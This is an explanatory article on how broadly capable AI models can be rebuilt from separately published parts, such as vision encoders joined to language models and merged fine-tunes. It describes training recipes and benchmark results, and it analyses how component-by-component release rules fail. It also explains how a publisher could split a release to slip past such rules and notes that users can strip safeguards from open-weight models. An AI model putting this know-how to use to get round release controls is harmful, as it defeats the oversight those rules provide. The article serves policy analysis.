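# Reassembling general AI capability from separately released model components

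## Release tiers and the parts of a model

Reassembling general AI capability means building a broadly capable AI model out of published parts, none of which is broadly capable alone. The parts might be a network that reads images, a few small add-ons for a language model, or several copies of one model that different groups have trained for different jobs. In the debate over open release, several recent proposals would sort AI models into release tiers, which set the terms for publishing each class of model, from free publication at the bottom to tight restrictions at the top. These proposals mostly treat a model as one finished thing, but builders often download parts and join them. A tier rule could therefore allow every part to be published and still fail to keep the general system out of public hands. Whether that happens in practice depends on the technical details of joining the parts,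 which differ greatly between methods.

### What people publish

A neural network's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the network has learned. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a developer uses a very large and broad body of data to produce a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further, for a shorter time and on narrower data, to improve it at some task or change how it behaves. An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a picture or a sound recording, into lists of numbers that another network can use. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what a base model does and is useless without that model. An expert module is a block of weights for one domain. It is part of a larger network that contains other such blocks and a small network that chooses among them.

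Anyone can publish any of these as a file on a public website. Each published file is an artifact, and an artifact that people can combine with others into a working model is a component. A complete fine-tuned model can also be a component, because builders sometimes merge the weights of several such models into one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers, from fully open models, whose developers also release the data and code and place no restrictions on use. The weights matter most for reassembly because a builder can join two networks without knowing what data either was trained on.

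Whether to allow open-weight models is still disputed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

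### Narrow models open, general models closed

One way to settle the argument is to publish narrow models and withhold general ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out the reasoning in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines narrow AI as a system trained for one task or a small family of tasks, which must be retrained for anything else. A general-purpose system performs a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't trained for. He thinks the important difference is predictability. Anyone who publishes a narrow model knows roughly what it can do. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will still only play chess, whereas GPT-4 was trained to generate text and picked up abilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

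Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Because a mistaken release cannot be undone, it makes sense to release only models whose release is unlikely to be a mistake.

Aguirre classifies systems by autonomy (how far they act without human oversight), generality (how broad their scope is and how well they take on new tasks) and intelligence (whether they match human experts at what they do best). A system's tier rises with the number of these properties in which it is strong, so his own scheme is more elaborate than "narrow open, general closed". In the table, FLOP means arithmetic operations, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

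| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Vary with risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guaranteed limits on risk, plus requirements such as a permanent kill switch |
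| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Aguirre would hold open-weight models to the same safety criteria as other models, and he tells assessors to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. In *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he goes further and asks for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, comparable to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. He also thinks an expert virology system should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because narrow systems can still be harmful.

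Aguirre leaves much open about how the tiers apply to parts of a model. In his examples, GPT-4 counts as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as strong in intelligence but not in generality. If AlphaFold is also weak in autonomy, as seems safe to assume, both belong in RT-1. The two together probably would not belong in RT-2, because Aguirre calls a general system's intelligence strong only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and protein folding is one task. He offers no way to decide the harder case of a general model with twenty such specialist systems attached.

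His definitions also treat modification inconsistently. A system has strong autonomy if it acts without much oversight or if someone can easily make it do so, but the definition of generality has no such clause. An assessor who follows the text must therefore consider how a small modification would affect a model's independence, but need not consider whether it would change the model's scope, as reassembly does.

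The omission is odd because Aguirre relies on combining components elsewhere. He recommends building systems from many components, none of them close to artificial general intelligence, so that only the whole is highly general and capable. He considers this a safety measure because people can monitor what passes between the components and keep control of the whole. But if narrow components can produce general capability under supervision, it is not obvious why they couldn't also do so without it, once they are public and someone else assembles them.

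### Tiers that rest on demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, start from evidence of safety rather than a list of properties. They leave numbered levels and thresholds to AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, but they describe a range of outcomes. Developers could still release most models with open weights. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could limit downloads to credentialed researchers, as biomedical repositories such as the UK Biobank do with their data. Other users could work with a model in a sandbox, without access to the weights. If no form of release is safe, Özcan and colleagues want the model withheld.

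They take modification seriously, but they mean changes a user makes to one model, by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking it (getting round its safeguards). They do not discuss adapters or merging. They ask funders to find out which components of AI systems contribute most to real-world risk, but by components they mean weights, data and code rather than separate pieces of a model.

Özcan and colleagues compare two assessments of biological risk that reached conclusions of very different urgency. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools such as protein engineering platforms, while the RAND Corporation mainly tested large language models. Özcan and colleagues take the difference as a reason to map each risk area more finely. Their example also seems to show a gap they may not have meant to highlight, since apparently neither assessment focused mainly on what the specialised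 tools and general models could do together.

A newer proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), explicitly addresses derivative models. Its bottom tier contains deliberately limited models with open weights, intended for learning. The middle tier is for research and development, with models open or gated according to capability. The top tier contains frontier systems that the public cannot download. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a published model provides little information about models derived from it, including merges. However, they still assign tiers one system at a time, giving each the highest tier that any of their four criteria indicates.

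Their scheme also relies heavily on the claim that a safety failure in a bottom-tier system "does not confer Tier 3 capability", because the tiers keep classes of capability apart. This is quite plausible for a single system, since removing the safeguards from a weak model leaves a weak model. But applying the claim to a collection of systems assumes that joining them won't produce Tier 3 capability, and they give no evidence for that.

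### The problem in symbols

Let S be a set of artifacts. Let C(S) be the capability of the best system that a competent builder could make from S with a fixed budget for extra training, and let T be the threshold above which a rule forbids open release. An artifact-by-artifact rule tests each artifact alone. The regulator checks that

C({i}) < T for every artifact i in S,

and what the regulator wants to know is whether C(S) < T. The check does not establish it. A builder can always leave the spare parts in the box, so C(S) is at least as large as the capability of the best single artifact. Nothing in the check limits it from above.

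Suppose T is 10 and three artifacts score 4, 6 and 7. If joining them adds nothing, C(S) is 7, and if it adds 2, C(S) is 9. The rule works in both cases, though with less margin in the second. If joining adds 4, the public has a system at 11 that the rule was supposed to withhold, even though every publisher complied. The gain from joining is G(S) = C(S) − max C({i}). The rule is sound for a given set exactly when G(S) is smaller than T − max C({i}), the gap between the best part and the threshold. It therefore rests on the empirical claim that gains from joining are small compared with that gap.

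The definition needs a budget because with unlimited money a builder could train a general model from scratch, and the published parts would be irrelevant. A claim of reassembly is interesting only if joining the parts costs far less than that. A single number for capability is a simplification, since a set of parts might cross a threshold in biology but stay well short of one in planning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model with detailed knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which becomes much riskier if it can interact with a second model that plans and reasons. It recommends evaluating a model's capabilities together with the other models and systems it might interact with. The two models in that example interact without having their weights joined, but C(S) covers both cases.

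The check is weakest for artifacts that exist only to be components. An adapter does nothing alone, so its C({i}) is zero and it passes at any threshold. To learn anything about it, a regulator has to test it on a base model, which means applying a combination rule, one that also covers what an artifact can do when joined to others. The regulator would naturally test it with P, the pool of everything already public. The test then measures C(P ∪ {i}), and the artifact's marginal contribution is C(P ∪ {i}) − C(P).

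Some release thresholds already shift as other models are released. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels by comparing them with other developers' models, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. A model that trails the strongest open models in a risky field can be released after routine checks. One that matches or beats those open models but trails the leading closed models needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. One that matches the leading closed models in even a single risky field needs proof of a sufficient safety margin before DeepSeek publishes the weights. The lowest level makes sense if models are substitutes, because a weaker model adds nothing for someone who already has a stronger one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a related point about substitutes, calling a capability threshold "a coherent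 trigger but an incomplete rule" because two equally capable models can warrant different policies if access to alternatives differs. Components, however, are complements, so even a weak one can be very useful to someone who has the piece it fits.

Training compute is fairly simple to count across parts. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, so a fine-tuned model's total includes its base model's compute, and the total for a distilled model, one trained on another model's outputs, includes its teacher's compute. His definition also covers merging, although he doesn't give it as an example. If two groups each use 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune the same base model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a merge of the two totals 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the shared base model counts once. However, this total is available only after somebody has built the combined model,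 which happens after the decision to release its parts. The total is also only a proxy for capability, as compute is in the thresholds of the EU's AI Act.

### One publisher who splits, or many who add up

A set S with every part below T and the whole above it can come about in two quite different ways.

In deliberate splitting, one actor has a general model, or a plan for one, and publishes it in pieces that each pass when judged alone. The crudest version is to cut a weight file in half and post the halves separately. Neither half has any capability by itself, but no sensible regulator would accept the result. So nobody applies an artifact-by-artifact rule in every case, and the disagreement is over which files to judge together. Subtler splitting is harder to recognise, as when one laboratory designs a family of specialist modules to fit into a common frame. Still, someone knew the whole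 set in advance, and there may be design documents to prove it.

Components can also accumulate without anyone planning it. One group publishes an encoder, another a language model, and a third a method of joining them, and none of them needs to know about the others. Toh and Jain describe public repositories that hold millions of models, many of them fine-tunes, merges and compressed versions of a much smaller number of base releases, with attribution becoming less complete at each re-upload. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) adds that every new system creates many new combinations with those already available, so a developer's judgement that a model is safe can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, at more than 200,000 in July 2025, which makes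 about 20 billion possible pairs. Most of those pairs are of no interest, because the networks are incompatible or combining them brings no benefit, but someone would have to identify the ones that matter.

Responsibility also differs between splitting and accumulation. Someone who splits a release evades the rule, so it seems fair to treat the pieces as one release. With accumulation, the artifact that carries the pool past T may be trivial, and its publisher would be blamed only because it was released last. Aguirre proposes joint and several liability, under which everyone responsible for a dangerous system answers for the harm it does, and he defends this partly by pointing to AI's long and complex value chain. But he applies it to those who create or host an advanced system, and he doesn't settle whether that includes the publisher of an encoder three steps back.

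### What to compare a combined model with

Claims that someone has rebuilt general capability from parts are easy to make and exaggerate. Testing one requires comparing the reassembled system with the best single part, the base model, and one model trained on all the data.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Medical fine-tune | 80 | 45 | 45 | 57 |
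| Legal fine-tune | 45 | 80 | 45 | 57 |
| Coding fine-tune | 45 | 45 | 80 | 57 |
| Combined model | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One model trained on all the data | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Combining models reassembles capability only if the result outperforms its best single part. Here the combined model does so on average, scoring 70 against 57. But each specialist beats it on the specialist's own subject, and a person with all three fine-tunes could send each question to the right one and score 80 on every subject without combining any weights. The mean therefore overstates the benefit of combining them. Tasks that need two skills at once, such as writing software that complies with a law on medical records, would be a better test because switching between specialists helps much less.

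The base model matters because the parts often descend from it and inherit its breadth. In the table, the combination scores 20 points higher than the base. Had the base scored 68, the gain would have been 2 points, and it would be more accurate to say that the base was already general and the fine-tunes improved it slightly. In that case, the release decision that mattered would have been whether to publish the base model, and restricting the later parts would have achieved very little.

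The model trained on all the data represents the model that a tier rule would withhold. It scores 8 points higher than the combination, and this gap measures what a builder loses by combining separately trained parts, provided that both had the same data and roughly the same training compute. How much the gap matters depends on the threshold, T. With T at 75, the rule withholds the jointly trained model, and the combination built from public parts stays below the threshold. With T at 65, the base model and all three fine-tunes can be released because their mean scores are below the threshold, but the combined model scores above it.

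## Joining an open vision encoder to an open language model

A builder can make a text-only language model accept images by attaching a vision encoder to it. A small trained network, called a connector, turns the encoder's output into input the language model can process. The result is a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. This method has the longest record of published experiments of any way to build a model from published parts.

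### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has a simple design, and *Imp* (2024) gives most of its dimensions. Its encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It has about 0.3 billion weights and produces a list of 1,024 numbers, called a feature, for each patch.

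A language model similarly turns text into lists of numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list, called an embedding, for each one. In a typical model with 7 billion weights, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The encoder's features have a different length, so the connector converts each one into a list of 4,096 numbers. The 576 converted features are then combined with the embeddings of the question in one sequence, which the language model processes as if it were all text, generating the answer one token at a time.

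The connector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers. Each layer has a matrix of weights plus one constant for every output:

- First layer: 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 4,198,400
- Second layer: 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,781,312
- Total: 20,979,712

That is about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of a 7-billion-weight language model. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 42 megabytes.

### The two training stages

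A new connector starts with random weights, and its output is noise to the language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out the two-stage recipe that most later builders adapted. Both stages minimise the same loss,

L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | image, question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

where aᵢ is the i-th token of the correct answer. The loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The stages differ in which weights the training may change.

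In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen but trained the connector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images.

The method needs open weights even though the language model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, because the error signal still has to pass back through the model to reach the connector. A company that sells access to a model through an interface normally returns text, which isn't enough on its own to train a connector this way.

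Both stages improve the model's scores. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 90.9% to 85.8%. Stopping after the first stage lowered the score from 85.1 to 21.5 on their own test of 90 questions about photographs, where 100 would match GPT-4 working from an accurate written description of each picture. The second stage changes both the connector and the language model, so the 64-point difference doesn't show how much each change contributed.

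### BLIP-2 and LLaVA

A few months before LLaVA, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) had joined the two networks in *BLIP-2* without changing either. Their connector was much more elaborate than LLaVA's, with 188 million weights. It used 32 trained queries to compress the encoder's features from 257 lists of 1,024 numbers into 32 lists of 768. They first trained it with the encoder alone, to match pictures with captions and to write captions, and then attached the language model. The training data contained 129 million images, and training the largest version took less than nine days on one machine with 16 A100s, the standard Nvidia data-centre chip of the time.

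BLIP-2 answered 65.0% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. Flamingo, a DeepMind system with 80 billion weights, scored 56.3% although it had 54 times as many trained weights. But Flamingo scored higher on OK-VQA, where the answers depend on outside knowledge, by 50.6% to 45.9%. Li and colleagues suspected that this was because Flamingo's 70-billion-weight language model contained more knowledge than their 11-billion-weight one.

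LLaVA replaced the elaborate connector with a single matrix and put more effort into the data. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates for each picture, but not the picture itself, and had it write the training questions and answers. They trained LLaVA on eight A100s. On 60 questions about 24 varied images, LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2 scored 38.1. GPT-4 also marked those answers, which probably favoured LLaVA because it had learned from GPT-4's writing. LLaVA also made some odd mistakes, such as confirming that a fridge containing strawberries and yogurt held strawberry yogurt.

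The follow-up, LLaVA-1.5, is a more useful guide to how much compute the joining takes. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on publicly available data, using 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. The stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100s, a total of 208 chip-hours, or at most about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the chips' peak speed. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), training a 13-billion-weight language model on a trillion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The joining takes around 0.3% as much compute, which is easily small enough to count as reassembly.

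Joining the two models takes little compute because of what each had already learned. CLIP learned from captions, so its features already reflect what people tend to mention when they describe a picture, and the language model could already hold a conversation. The second training stage of the original LLaVA also relied on text from GPT-4, a closed model that isn't listed among LLaVA's components.

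### How developers build current models

The leading open models mostly start from separately trained parts and then train them together for a very long time. For example, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family took SigLIP-2, a published encoder, and trained it further on images of varying size. They joined it to their own Qwen3 language models through a two-layer connector that merges each 2×2 square of features into one token. Extra connectors feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The first stage trained only the connectors, on about 67 billion tokens. The developers then unfroze everything and trained on about 2.1 trillion more, so the stage closest to pure assembly used about 3% of the training tokens.

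Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi K2.5 with early fusion, in which images enter training near the beginning. The usual alternative is late fusion, in which a developer adds images to a finished language model. Still, K2.5 started from an existing text model, Kimi-K2-Base, which then went through about 15 trillion tokens of mixed training, according to NVIDIA's model card. Z.ai took a similar approach with *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026). It trained a new encoder to imitate two published ones, combined the new encoder with a language-only base, and mixed text and images throughout the later training.

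Kimi K3, from July 2026, moves further from using ready-made parts. Moonshot trained its vision encoder from scratch by next-token prediction, the task language models learn from, according to arxiviq's summary of *Kimi K3*. Smaller developers still use ready-made parts. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a document-reading model that combines an encoder from the French company Mistral with a Qwen3 language model and a new two-layer connector. As far as the description shows, the two suppliers only had to publish their weights.

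| System | Encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| LLaVA, first stage | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage | Frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Qwen3-VL, first stage | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, later stages | Trained | Trained | Trained |

Experiments on fusion give developers some reason to train the parts together. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early fusion did better when the two designs had the same total number of weights. When both started from pretrained weights, early fusion could match late fusion with longer training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds a trade-off, with early fusion better at preserving skill with text and late fusion better at vision. Late fusion's advantage in vision shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model four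 times as large has half the advantage, while its disadvantage in text stays about the same. For a fixed number of tokens, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also favours introducing images early and in small proportions. A laboratory that can train on trillions of tokens should therefore probably train the parts together. Late fusion suits a developer who has only eight chips and a weekend, which is too little to train the parts together at that scale.

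The same design can control a robot. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes RT-2 and OpenVLA, which put visual tokens into a language model and produce motor commands. To train a model to produce these commands, the builder needs recordings of robots at work, which are much scarcer than captioned pictures.

### What each part contributes

A common view of these models is that joining adds a new kind of input, while nearly all the breadth of capability comes from the language model. BLIP-2 tests this fairly directly by swapping the encoder and the language model separately. ViT-g is the larger of its two encoders. Its FlanT5 language models were trained to follow instructions, unlike its OPT models.

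| Encoder | Language model | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | OPT, 2.7 billion | 49.7 | 30.2 |
| ViT-g | OPT, 2.7 billion | 52.3 | 31.7 |
| ViT-g | OPT, 6.7 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| ViT-L | FlanT5-XL | 62.3 | 39.4 |
| ViT-g | FlanT5-XL | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| ViT-g | FlanT5-XXL | 65.0 | 45.9 |

The larger encoder added at most 2.6 points, while replacing the small OPT model with FlanT5-XL, which is of similar size, added at least 9 points on each test. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar pattern on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. Moving from a 7- to a 13-billion-weight language model added 5 points, the two-layer connector added 1.5, and a higher-resolution encoder slightly lowered the score. A better language model helped more than a better encoder in these comparisons, but every encoder tested was good, so the results don't show that the encoder contributes little.

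Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They joined the vision encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only model from Z.ai with 743 billion weights. They froze both and trained only a connector of about 50 million weights. They also joined the encoder to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra. They gave each system the same questions with and without the pictures. The questions came from MMMU, which contains university-level exam questions; MMMU-Pro, a harder version; and BLINK, which tests perception, for example by asking which of two points is nearer the camera.

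| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, image | Nemotron, no image | Nemotron, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

With the pictures, GLM-5.2 scores 45 points above guessing on MMMU, and without them it scores 37 points above. The language model alone therefore supplies about five-sixths of the margin on MMMU, and it supplies about two-thirds on MMMU-Pro. On the BLINK questions with one image it supplies nothing, and the whole margin of 9 points depends on the encoder and connector. So the common view is right about exam knowledge and wrong about perception. That view also depends partly on the choice of test, because an exam that people can pass without looking at the pictures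 will always overstate the language model's contribution.

Besides remembering facts, larger language models apparently make better use of the same visual information. Lee and colleagues joined the same encoder to four sizes of Qwen3 with an identical recipe. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% with 4 billion weights to 45.3% with 14 billion, then levelled off, while accuracy without the pictures stayed flat. Lee and colleagues infer from the near-identical scores of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron that the task itself limits accuracy. Their later result makes this doubtful, because GLM-5.3 reached 62.9% with the same training recipe, although under different generation settings.

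They also looked for the point at which visual concepts appear, and found that most of the recognition happens in the encoder and connector. A simple classifier applied to the connector's output scored 0.96 at separating an object from its background, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03.

The assembled GLM-5.2 was poor at comparing pictures. It had trained only on single images, and when a question came with several, 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer. But the same parts could do better with a little more training. Lee and colleagues trained the connector further on just 1,000 examples of matching points between two views, with the views pasted into one image, and accuracy on that BLINK task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. A regulator who tests one assembled version therefore learns only a lower limit on what the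 same parts can do, and a determined builder might exceed it with little extra training.

These results call for some caution because Lee and colleagues work for Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, and ran most of the main experiments only once. They started from Kimi's own connector, refitted to the new language model, and an AI model wrote the text of their training examples. They also didn't train GLM-5.2 and the encoder jointly for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by keeping both frozen. Even so, the experiment shows that joint training doesn't stop people from taking a model apart, since a competitor's model could use Kimi K2.6's encoder once Moonshot had published it.

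These figures also show how a rule that tests each component separately can fail. If a rule forbade the open release of anything scoring above 50% on MMMU-Pro, GLM-5.2 could be released because it scores 42.3%, and so could the encoder and connector, because neither can answer questions on its own. Joined, the three score 56.8%. However, GLM-5.2 was already a very large general model, and a rule that kept such models closed would presumably have covered it for its text abilities alone. Controlling the encoder could matter for thresholds that depend on vision, such as skill at operating a computer from its screen, but CLIP, SigLIP-2 and the Mistral and Kimi encoders are already public, so withholding one more would probably achieve little.

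## Merging the weights of fine-tuned models

Model merging uses arithmetic on the weights of several models to produce a single network no larger than any one of them, whereas a vision-language model keeps its parts separate. A builder downloads the files, combines the weights at each position and saves the result. The basic methods need no training and can run on an ordinary processor. *AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 38,000 merged language models on Hugging Face, so the practice is already routine.

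### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the method its usual form. They define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is the full list of the base model's weights, and θₜ is the same list after fine-tuning on task t. To merge n models, a builder adds their task vectors, scales the sum by a number λ and adds the result to the base:

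θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With one task vector and λ = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With several task vectors, the builder normally tries different values of λ on held-out questions and keeps the best. Ilharco and colleagues call the procedure task arithmetic. Plain averaging of the n models' weights is the special case λ = 1/n.

One test of merging used CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned separately for eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or classifying satellite photographs. Merging two of these models preserved an average of 98.9% of each specialist's accuracy on its own task. Merging all eight preserved 91.2%.

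### Why the models need a common base

Adding weights position by position makes sense only if each position has the same role in every model. Networks trained from different random starts rarely meet that condition, even if they behave identically. For example, a network with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), can output h₁ + h₂, which is the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives each unit an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

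Naively averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually ruins their performance. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes this to the n! possible orderings of the units in a layer with n units. Fine-tuned copies of one base model avoid the problem because their units start in the same order and mostly keep their original roles during fine-tuning.

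Fine-tuned copies also stay close together. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of a model's error, and let K be a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. For two trained models, Song and Zheng give the bound

ℓ((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The left side is the extra loss from averaging, and its bound grows with the square of the distance between the models. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining can change weights by around 0.03. If every weight moved fifteen times as far, the bound would be 225 times as large. A common base is therefore not quite enough, because two models trained from it can drift too far apart.

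The merged model may have both skills because it keeps roughly the information that each specialist extracts. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two task vectors to the base produces internal features close to the sum of the features in the two fine-tuned models. The task vectors in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment were also nearly at right angles, except where tasks were alike, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. This probably helps, because moving along one vector then has little effect along another.

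### TIES and DARE

Task vectors still interfere. One fine-tune may raise a weight that another lowers, and many small, unimportant changes can dilute an important one. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with both problems in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes (the top 20% in their default recipe) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
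3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

The builder then scales the result by λ and adds it to the base. Suppose two fine-tunes have the task vectors (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). With nothing trimmed, the methods change the three weights as follows.

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Averaging | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
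| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The methods differ most on the second weight. The two changes sum to 0.1, so TIES chooses the positive sign, keeps one model's change of 0.3 at full strength and discards the other's change of −0.2. Averaging nearly cancels both. Discarding the smaller change is worthwhile only if the larger one matters more.

Yadav and colleagues found that reversing the signs of the largest changes made by fine-tuning severely damaged a model's performance, while reversing the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect. They also merged eleven sets of small vectors, each trained on one task to rescale a model's internal signals. Their merging method, TIES, scored 66.4, while a single set trained on all eleven tasks scored 73.1. Using the signs from the jointly trained set raised the merge's score to 72.0, so wrong signs account for most of the gap. However, a builder who already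 has the jointly trained set doesn't need the merge.

DARE, from Yu and colleagues, thins task vectors at random before the builder merges them by task arithmetic, TIES or another method. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.001. Each unit in a large model sums thousands of terms, so the errors presumably tend to cancel. Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the changes with little harm, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. When two vectors are thinned at p = 0.9, they overlap on only about 1% of the weights, so they conflict much less. DARE failed on models that had gone through continued pretraining, where the changes are larger.

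Using DARE with task arithmetic, Yu and colleagues merged language models with 13 billion weights that other developers had fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code. Adding the instruction model to the mathematics model improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.2%. Adding the instruction model to the coding model improved results on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, by 19.6%. The MBPP gain is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against the coding model alone, and the instruction model may have been better at programming.

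### How much a merge keeps

For a fuller comparison, the table averages scores from Lu and colleagues, who merged two 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, one for chat and one for code, using five methods. The scores are for explaining and writing programs in three languages, and for five subjects from MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam-style test.

| Model | Explaining code | Writing code | Exam subjects |
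|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 13.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Coding model | 19.1 | 48.8 | 21.4 |
| Averaging | 18.6 | 43.7 | 27.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.1 | 45.3 | 27.9 |
| TIES | 15.9 | 35.5 | 22.9 |
| DARE with averaging | 22.1 | 45.3 | 27.9 |
| DARE with TIES | 19.8 | 35.6 | 27.0 |

Over all eleven scores behind the table, the task arithmetic merge averages 31.1, compared with 28.3 for the coding model, the better of the two models merged. A user who sent coding questions to one model and exam questions to the other would also average 31.1, so the merge's benefit is mostly that the user needs only one model. The exception is explaining code, which plausibly requires both a programmer's knowledge and a chat model's fluency. On that task, the merge scores 2.9 points higher than the better of the two models, but nearly all of that gain comes from Java, so it could be chance.

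A merged model also tends to perform worse than a single model trained on all the data. Yadav and colleagues measured the difference on seven language tasks for T5, an older Google model, and on eight image tasks for CLIP.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
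| Averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

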